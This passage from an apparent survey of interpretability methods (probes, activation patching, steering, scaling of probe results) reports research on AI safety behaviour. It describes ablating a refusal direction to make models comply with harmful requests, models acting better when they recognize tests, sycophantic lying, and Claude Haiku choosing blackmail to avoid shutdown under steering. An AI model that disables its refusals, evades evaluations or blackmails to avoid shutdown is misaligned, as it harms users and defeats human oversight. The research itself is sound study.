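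A shortage of data is easier to check. *Before the Choice* (2026) used probes to look for traces of continuations that a model does not choose. Its main probe had only 2,625 training examples for activations of width 5,376, and the study's main hypothesis failed. The study also included positive controls, which are probes for information that should be present. One was only 39% accurate with about 218 training examples, but reached 62% with 421 and 75% with 852. If the researchers had stopped at 218, they might have concluded that the information was missing. They caution that even with the larger sample, a probe that can find one kind of information may miss another.

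### Controls for a probing study

No single control covers all these problems, so the table lists the main mundane explanations for a high score and comparisons that can rule them out.

| Possible explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The probe memorized its training texts | Test it on held-out texts, with no variants of the training ones |
| The researcher picked a lucky layer | Choose the layer on one set of texts and report accuracy on another |
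| Words or positions recur in the test texts | Give each word or position a random label |
| The wording gives the answer away | Train a classifier on the text alone |
| Any network this wide would do | Run the same probe on an untrained copy |
| Another property matches the labels | Test on texts where the two properties disagree |

Inflated probe scores often come from having variants of the same text in both the training and test sets, because the probe can then recognize the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) avoids this by keeping all versions of a question in the same set.

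The choice of layer matters more in a deep model because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. Suppose a researcher tests probes for a property that is absent from all 80 layers of a model, using 100 test statements. If the layers' results were independent, the best would be about 62% accurate by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect would be smaller. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) chose each model's layer by how well its activations clustered by emotion, but did not fully separate that choice from the test data. It therefore presents its probe scores as evidence that the information is readable, rather than as exact estimates of how well it can be read.

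The easiest check on a probe is to retrain it with shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to about chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. If a probe trained on shuffled labels scored well above chance, that would suggest a leak between training and test data or a shortcut that shuffling had left intact.

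Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the text helps to show what the model has added. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested a probe for moral judgements on pairs of sentences that contain the same morally loaded verb, so the verb alone could not reveal the answer. A classifier based on single words scored 0.63, while the probe scored 0.85 on types of sentence absent from its training data. *Excess Separability* combines this check with randomised labels, and requires the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface wording, because almost any probe would look impressive beside a weak one.

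## Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because later parts of a network respond only to some directions in its activations. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations, three quarters of the total, have no effect. Along these dimensions, the neurons' contributions cancel out when the layer adds them up. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such directions "causally disconnected". A probe on the neurons could read a concept perfectly from these directions even though nothing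 later in the model depends on them.

Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores. But information in the stream may still be irrelevant to a particular task. It may be left over from an earlier step, or the model may use it only for other kinds of text.

### Three ways to change an activation

The first method is to project a direction out. If *r* is a direction of length 1 and *x* is an activation, the new activation is

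*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

This sets the reading along *r* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *r* unchanged.

The second method, activation swapping (usually called activation patching), copies a value from one input to another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of finding where a model stores the location of a landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
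2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

Researchers can also replace only the component of an activation *x* along one direction *r* with that of the stored activation *s*, using *x*′ = *x* + (*r* · *s* − *r* · *x*) *r*.

The third method, steering, adds a multiple of the direction: *x*′ = *x* + α*r*. For example, when Claude models drew faces out of text characters, Anthropic turned frowns into smiles by steering the models' features.

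The table applies all three methods to the activation (3, 1), with *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Intervention | New activation | Reading along *r* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Projecting *r* out | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Swapping in the reading from (5, 5) | (5.64, 4.52) | 7 |
| Steering with α = 5 | (6, 5) | 7.6 |

Projecting a direction out tests whether the model's output depends on it. Swapping activations between two real inputs tests whether a difference between them explains why the model answers them differently. Steering along the direction tests only whether it can change the output, which it might do even if the model never normally uses it that way.

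Removing a direction may also leave the model's behavior unchanged because other components compensate, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair as one reason that fully reverse-engineering a model still seems a long way off.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of concept

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, with no board or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorized the games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

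Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, hardly better than on an untrained network, while probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the neural probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its activations were not edited. The edits worked equally well for boards that could never arise in legal play.

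The model clearly used something like a board, and Li and colleagues concluded that its representation was essentially non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a closely related representation was linear, using linear probes with the "mine" and "yours" labels described earlier. Adding the right direction to the stream at every layer flipped a disc and reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the average error from 2.73 to 0.02.

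A probe therefore tests the researcher's choice of concept as well as the model. The model has to apply the same rule for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more convenient categories for it than black and white, which seem natural to a person watching the game. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

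The successful edits of 2022 could not have revealed the mistake, because in any given position, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. An edit based on either pair of labels has the same effect on the legal moves. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses some information without showing which concept the model uses to represent it.

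Othello-GPT's internal board also doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes all the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect it has a simpler method for nearly full boards. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changes the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model therefore seems to use both methods.

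*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. The result is not limited to one small network, but Othello is far simpler than the world people write about.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Researchers can test whether a language model uses a property by removing information about it and measuring whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, projected the directions it used out of BERT's representations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

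Removing many directions can harm a model regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
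|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

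The probes could identify the starts and ends of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions at all. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is too few to measure a correlation well. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which leaves very little of the activation, whichever directions they are.

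The finding that BERT didn't use phrase boundaries applies only to this layer and this task. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, BERT predicted 58% correctly, and removing the phrase boundaries from its middle layers lowered its accuracy somewhat. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers but no longer use them by the last layer.

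Projection also removes only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. The later layers evidently rebuilt much of the information from what was left, so even if removing a property from an early layer has little effect, the model may still need it.

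### The refusal direction

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of these refusals in 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the model's mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from its mean activation on 128 harmful ones. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

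The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Projecting out the direction at every layer and position led them to refuse far fewer. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on maths problems, down from 91.2%. But the largest model in each family scored 1 to 3.5 points lower on a test of truthfulness, perhaps because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which models tend to refuse to discuss.

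The same method worked across a 40-fold range of model sizes, but its effect depended on the model family and the prompt. On another set of harmful requests, the altered Qwen 72B complied with 78%. The altered Llama 2 70B complied with 63%, but only 4% when its prompt included Meta's default safety instructions. Those instructions could evidently still make the model refuse without the direction.

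It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A probe for harmfulness would then correctly classify the request as harmful even though the model complies.

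Directions other than the one found in 2024 also control refusal. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests the model lacks the ability to fulfil. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation left other components of refusal in place. The 2024 experiments thus found a direction that is enough to control refusal, but they did not show that refusal consists of that direction alone.

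### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's researchers have run similar experiments on closed production models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

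To find out why, they used learned features, including one that is normally active on the correct answer. Under harm pressure, this feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. The correct answer could therefore be read from the activations, but it often did not determine the output.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that normally find the correct option and copy its letter, much like the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla. Goel and colleagues found that these heads often attended to the wrong option, which ruled out the possibility that they still chose the right answer and a later layer reversed it. A feature that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative affected the heads' queries. Together with features that detect harm, it lowered their attention to the right answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone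 raised accuracy to 93%.

This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers identified a route from the feature to the answer and reversed the error by intervening on that route. The account is still incomplete. Turning up harm detection on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but turning it down on the right answer did not reliably restore accuracy. Part of the activation that the learned features did not capture also interacted with the refusal feature. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

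The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements. Assistant training must have either created this mechanism or extended it to multiple-choice questions.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness means that a model represents that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions this. This is a problem for safety tests because the model might behave better in them than in real use. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

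They obtained such directions from sparse autoencoder features and from pairs of contrasting prompts. In an example from Hua, who worked on a similar project, one prompt tells the model that a scenario is fiction and the other tells it that the scenario is real. Google DeepMind notes that the sparse autoencoders did not beat the best direction, which came from a single pair of prompts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that steering also made the model mention much less often that it might be in a test.

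Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that the model's recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the features Anthropic identified explained little of why the model behaved worse in some trials than in others. This is consistent with the steering result because every trial was a test, so the features may have been active in nearly all of them and varied too little to predict much about behaviour.

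How recognizing a test affects the model's behavior is unknown. Anthropic points out that it could simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the model need not be strategically deceiving anyone. Even with evaluation awareness suppressed, the model behaved about as well as earlier Claude models or better.

Steering could also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model in some unrelated way, and Google DeepMind considers ruling this out a core difficulty of such work. For example, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs. One check is to steer equally strongly along unrelated directions and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

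Evaluation awareness can be readable in a model's internal representations without having a large effect on its behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a network into a state that no text would produce, and we may then learn little from its response about how it normally works. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If we steer in a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the halfway point is only about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along the curved surface on which the activations naturally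 lie.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The paper classes these departures as harmless or harmful depending on how the rest of the network responds to the unusual values.

Some interventions change a model's activations only slightly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far steering, swapping and adding noise moved the activations of Google's Gemma 3. The cosine similarity between the original and altered activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, stayed above 0.99. Their lengths changed by no more than 10%, about as much as they vary between ordinary inputs. These results make general disruption less likely, but such measures can miss a change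 that is large for a direction along which activations normally vary little.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how such a change can create an illusion, using a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input *x*, the hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*.

The first unit contains the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Now suppose a researcher swaps activations along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3:

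| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | (3, 0, 3) | 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 2 × 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Input 3, after the swap | (4, 1, 3) | 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 |

The output changes to 5 because the swap uses the information in the idle first unit to activate the dormant second one. A researcher who saw only the changed output could wrongly conclude that they had found where the network stores its input.

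The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP layer for a direction that represented which of the two names came first. Swapping the activations' component along this direction between sentences with opposite name orders reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the whole layer's activations slightly increased the preference for the correct name. The part that cannot affect the output separated the two name orders better than the part that can, so a probe would have favoured it.

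A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reversed the preference on average. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name-mover heads still left a reduction of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues also traced which heads write to this direction. They regard the residual stream as less prone to the illusion because earlier components can't bypass it.

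Researchers disagree about how often the illusion occurs in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the debate and adds artificial pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on ordinary prompts, so an intervention that works through them succeeds for the wrong reason. The paper uses these known cases to score methods for detecting such interventions.

### Similar features with different effects

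A direction that classifies well may also steer badly even when no illusion is involved, as in the earlier example of a truth probe that corrected for a statement's length. Learned features present a similar problem. In *Circuits Updates* in May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner described two features in a Claude model that were active on text about the colour green and raised the scores of words for green. When they asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

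Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections predict which features will steer a model. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means Opus always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 when given examples of the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes. The score improved to 0.355 when Opus was also given the later features that each one connects to, but predicting which feature will steer a model remains difficult.

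They also tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Haiku normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one feature made it choose blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. The feature that had an effect was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for merely discussing it.

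## What probes find as models grow

If a concept depends on scale, the same probe should find it in large models but not in small ones. Researchers have run many such comparisons, and probes often read concepts better in larger models. But much of the improvement may come from training data, factual knowledge or the number of labelled examples rather than from a clearer representation of the concept.

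### How many neurons a probe needs

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for more than 100 properties, such as a word's part of speech, the language of a text and a person's occupation. Each probe could use at most *k* neurons from one MLP layer, with *k* ranging from 256 down to 1. If a probe can detect a property from one neuron, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for it. Probes were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that have the property) and recall (the share of cases with the property that the probe flags).

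On average, probes needed fewer neurons to detect a property in larger models, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people could be detected from fewer neurons as the models grew. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" required about the same number at every size. Some of the simplest properties required the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

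Gurnee and colleagues use text in capital letters to explain the last pattern. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capitals then performs worse on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions. Cammarata's 2026 essay describes the same splitting in image networks.

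Even the 70-million-parameter model had a neuron for French. Switching it off raised the model's loss on French text by 8%, while switching off a French neuron in the largest model raised that model's loss by 0.2%. The larger model depended far less on any single neuron to represent French.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear regressions to predict a place's coordinates, or the date associated with a person, artwork or headline, from the residual stream at the last token of its name. The table gives R² on held-out names for the three Llama 2 models.

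| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores rose with size in every row, and also across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But the Llama 2 models scored much higher than the Pythia models, even though the smallest Llama 2 is almost the same size as the largest Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the difference comes from the training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 300 billion for Pythia. If a model never learned where a school in Brooklyn is, its activations can't encode the school's location, however well they represent location in general.

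The spelling of a place's name alone also carries a good deal of information about its location. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names, without a language model, and got an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for the United States, both well below what the probes achieved. For New York, the R² was 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The 70-billion-parameter model's 0.359 falls inside that range, and the smallest model's 0.219 falls below it. Although New York shows the largest proportional gain in the table, its results are not good evidence that any of these models has a map of the city.

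A probe could also score well on the world data if the model represented only which country a place is in. The probe would learn each country's coordinates from the training labels and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 0.5. The share was about 0.07 for countries in the training data. For countries left out, it was 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

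The probes therefore learned something beyond country membership, but a model ten times larger was hardly better on this test. In plots of the predictions, the probes put an unfamiliar country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates.

### What "more abstract" means

Researchers often say that larger models have more abstract concepts. They can test this by training a probe on one topic, format or language and trying it on another. Marks and Tegmark did this with probes for truth in the same three Llama 2 models.

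"The Geometry of Truth" examined how three language models of different sizes represent true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the smallest model, activations grouped by surface details, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, the direction was the same for both. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

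Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, put a number on this property. Let *u*₁ be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones in one context, and *u*₂ the same difference in another. Their abstraction score is the cosine similarity of the two:

α = (*u*₁ · *u*₂) / (‖*u*₁‖ ‖*u*₂‖)

Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe in the first context and set its threshold at the midpoint for the second. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its error rate in the second context is about

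Φ(−α‖*u*₂‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖*u*₂‖ is four times σ, the probe is wrong 2% of the time at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, and half the time at α = 0. At α = −1, it is wrong 98% of the time.

Negative scores help explain why truth probes can fail on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent both truth and close association, such as that between Paris and France, which goes with truth in plain statements and against it in negated ones. If the model represents truth with strength *T* and association with strength *A*, along perpendicular directions, then *u*₁ is proportional to (*T*, *A*) and *u*₂ to (*T*, −*A*), so

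α = (*T*² − *A*²) / (*T*² + *A*²)

A probe trained on plain statements misclassifies most negated ones when association is twice as strong as truth (α = −0.6), but transfers fairly well to them when truth is twice as strong (α = 0.6). In both cases the model contains a truth direction, and the probe could be nearly perfect on plain statements.

Probe results can also vary between layers of one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way transferred well to negated statements.

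In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed to transfer to negated statements on any of six topics, while probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 transferred on all six. The two models differ in training data as well as size, and the paper relates the improvement to general capability.

### Why transfer says more than accuracy

Testing a probe on a new kind of text also makes it harder for the probe to succeed by learning the wording. Garg trained classifiers on only the words and letters of Marks and Tegmark's statements and compared them with the published probes.

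| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy from text alone | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | More number comparisons | 0.97 to 0.99 | 1.00 at best |
| Number comparisons | Meanings of Spanish words | 0.49 | up to 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Negated meanings of Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can do very well on number comparisons without detecting truth. That shortcut doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so a probe's score of 0.97 on Spanish is much better evidence that it detects truth than a perfect score on numbers would be.

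Garg found a similar problem with probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a Llama 2 chat model. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, while a classifier given only the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these traits, so the test could not show whether the model represented the traits.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 transferred well among five types of truth but did not detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. An 8-billion-parameter Llama showed a similar pattern, so the extra size had not solved the problem. Later training made a clearer difference, as probes transferred substantially better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in the base models than in the chat models made from them.

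*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that models have no universal truth direction, because probes trained on different tasks rarely transferred and mostly pointed in different directions. But it counts any two directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which includes directions only 61 degrees apart. Two probes can also point in different directions because each corrects for a different irrelevant feature, as in the earlier example, where the best probe pointed 39 degrees away from truth. In the 2026 study of Llama 3.3, a probe trained on all the text types together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though probes trained on a single type often missed it.

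Small models may lack such a shared direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on several datasets and tested them on another. Compared with training on a single dataset, this improved transfer to science questions by 31 percentage points in Qwen2 7B and 42 in Mistral 7B, but by only 0.3 to 5.2 points in GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were also base models, while the others were instruction-tuned, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of size.

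Marks and Tegmark also checked whether truth directions influence the larger model more. They added or subtracted a direction and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means an effect as large as changing the statement's actual truth. With logistic regression trained on statements about cities, shifting false statements toward true scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one. With difference-of-means directions from the same statements, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.58. In these results, whether the influence appeared to grow or shrink with scale depended on the probe.

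### Smooth curves for safety probes

In the largest controlled comparison, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on six tasks that included judging truth and detecting harmful requests. They built their data from pairs of texts that differ in only a few words, so that a probe could not rely on general wording. For example, they paired the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false one that replaces the Army with the Marine Corps.

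With a million labels, the error on truth, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. For *N* billion parameters, the error was close to

*E*(*N*) = 0.15 *N*^(−0.22)

Each doubling in size therefore cuts the error by about 14%. In the other families, a doubling cut it by between 7% (Ministral-3) and 24% (Qwen3.5). The error followed a curve of this shape on all six tasks, with different constants, and no concept appeared suddenly at a particular size.

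Wu and Wei also varied the number of labels, *D*. For truth in Qwen2.5, they found

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls towards *E*(*N*) as the number of labels grows. The table gives the AUROC that this formula implies. The formula was typically off by about 0.03.

| Parameters | 1,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
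|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 10 billion | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Probes trained on 1,000 labels detect little sign that the smallest of these models represents truth, but probes trained on 100,000 labels detect it clearly. A study with few labels can therefore make a concept look absent from a small model when it is only harder to detect. Most of the comparisons described here used hundreds of examples or a few tens of thousands.

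Probes on larger models needed far fewer labels, even though we might expect those models' wider activations to require more. The probe on the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240 labels to cover half the distance from chance to its best score, while the probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200. Width alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

Differences in knowledge are harder to rule out as an explanation for the falling error. Only a model that has learned something about Bruce Darnell can represent whether the statement about him is true. Larger models recall more obscure facts, so the error would fall with size even if small models represented the truth of the facts they knew as clearly as large models do. The sycophancy task reuses these facts, so it has the same problem. Restricting the test to facts that every model can state correctly would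 help separate what a model knows from how easily a probe can read it. Wu and Wei also tested each probe on the kind of text it was trained on, so their curves do not show whether larger models have more abstract concepts in Yang and colleagues' sense.

### Problem difficulty

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 models for problem difficulty. They used 500 problems from each of three sets and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. They then fitted a power law to how far this correlation fell short of 1.

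| Problems | Who determined the difficulty | Best correlation | Reduction in the gap for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC maths competitions | People | 0.88 | 10% |
| Codeforces programming contests | People | 0.81 | 14% |
| GSM8K school maths | Language models | 0.58 | 5% |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. But the human-based and model-based ratings cover different problems. The model-based ratings are for school maths problems, which might vary less in difficulty or have noisier ratings. Researchers would need both kinds of ratings for the same problems to tell whether this explains the result.

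The growth was also modest. Scores on the competition problems ranged from about 0.82 to 0.89, so even the weakest models represented most of what the best ones did. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, explained 40% of the variation in the gap for those problems and 12% for school maths. The rest presumably reflects differences in training, architecture and chance.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

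*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from 203 pairs of prompts and used it to classify 400 other prompts as tests or ordinary requests. If the trend held, developers could forecast how well future models would recognize a safety test.

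Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same sources of prompts but covered more sizes within a family. The trend broke down:

| Family | Sizes | Best AUROC at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.87, 0.69 |

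Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out of their main analysis because its results were anomalous, which they attributed to possible exposure to test data. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized these prompts and found none. Dropping a family that does not fit the trend also makes the trend look stronger than it is.

Another weakness is that their measure uses the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in either direction. A probe that ranks most tests below most ordinary requests therefore counts as a success, as does one that ranks them correctly. Both studies also picked the best layer using the same prompts they reported results on, which favours deeper models.

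The best probe in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was at a relative depth of 0.021, the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention and averaged them over the prompt, so the probe's input was the average of the word embeddings, before attention had combined information across words. Its AUROC of 0.75 suggests that much of the distinction can be predicted from the prompts' vocabulary. Manek tentatively proposes that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly and so make it available earlier, but word embeddings can't represent the context of a prompt. A text-only classifier like Garg's would show how much of the score can be achieved without a language model.

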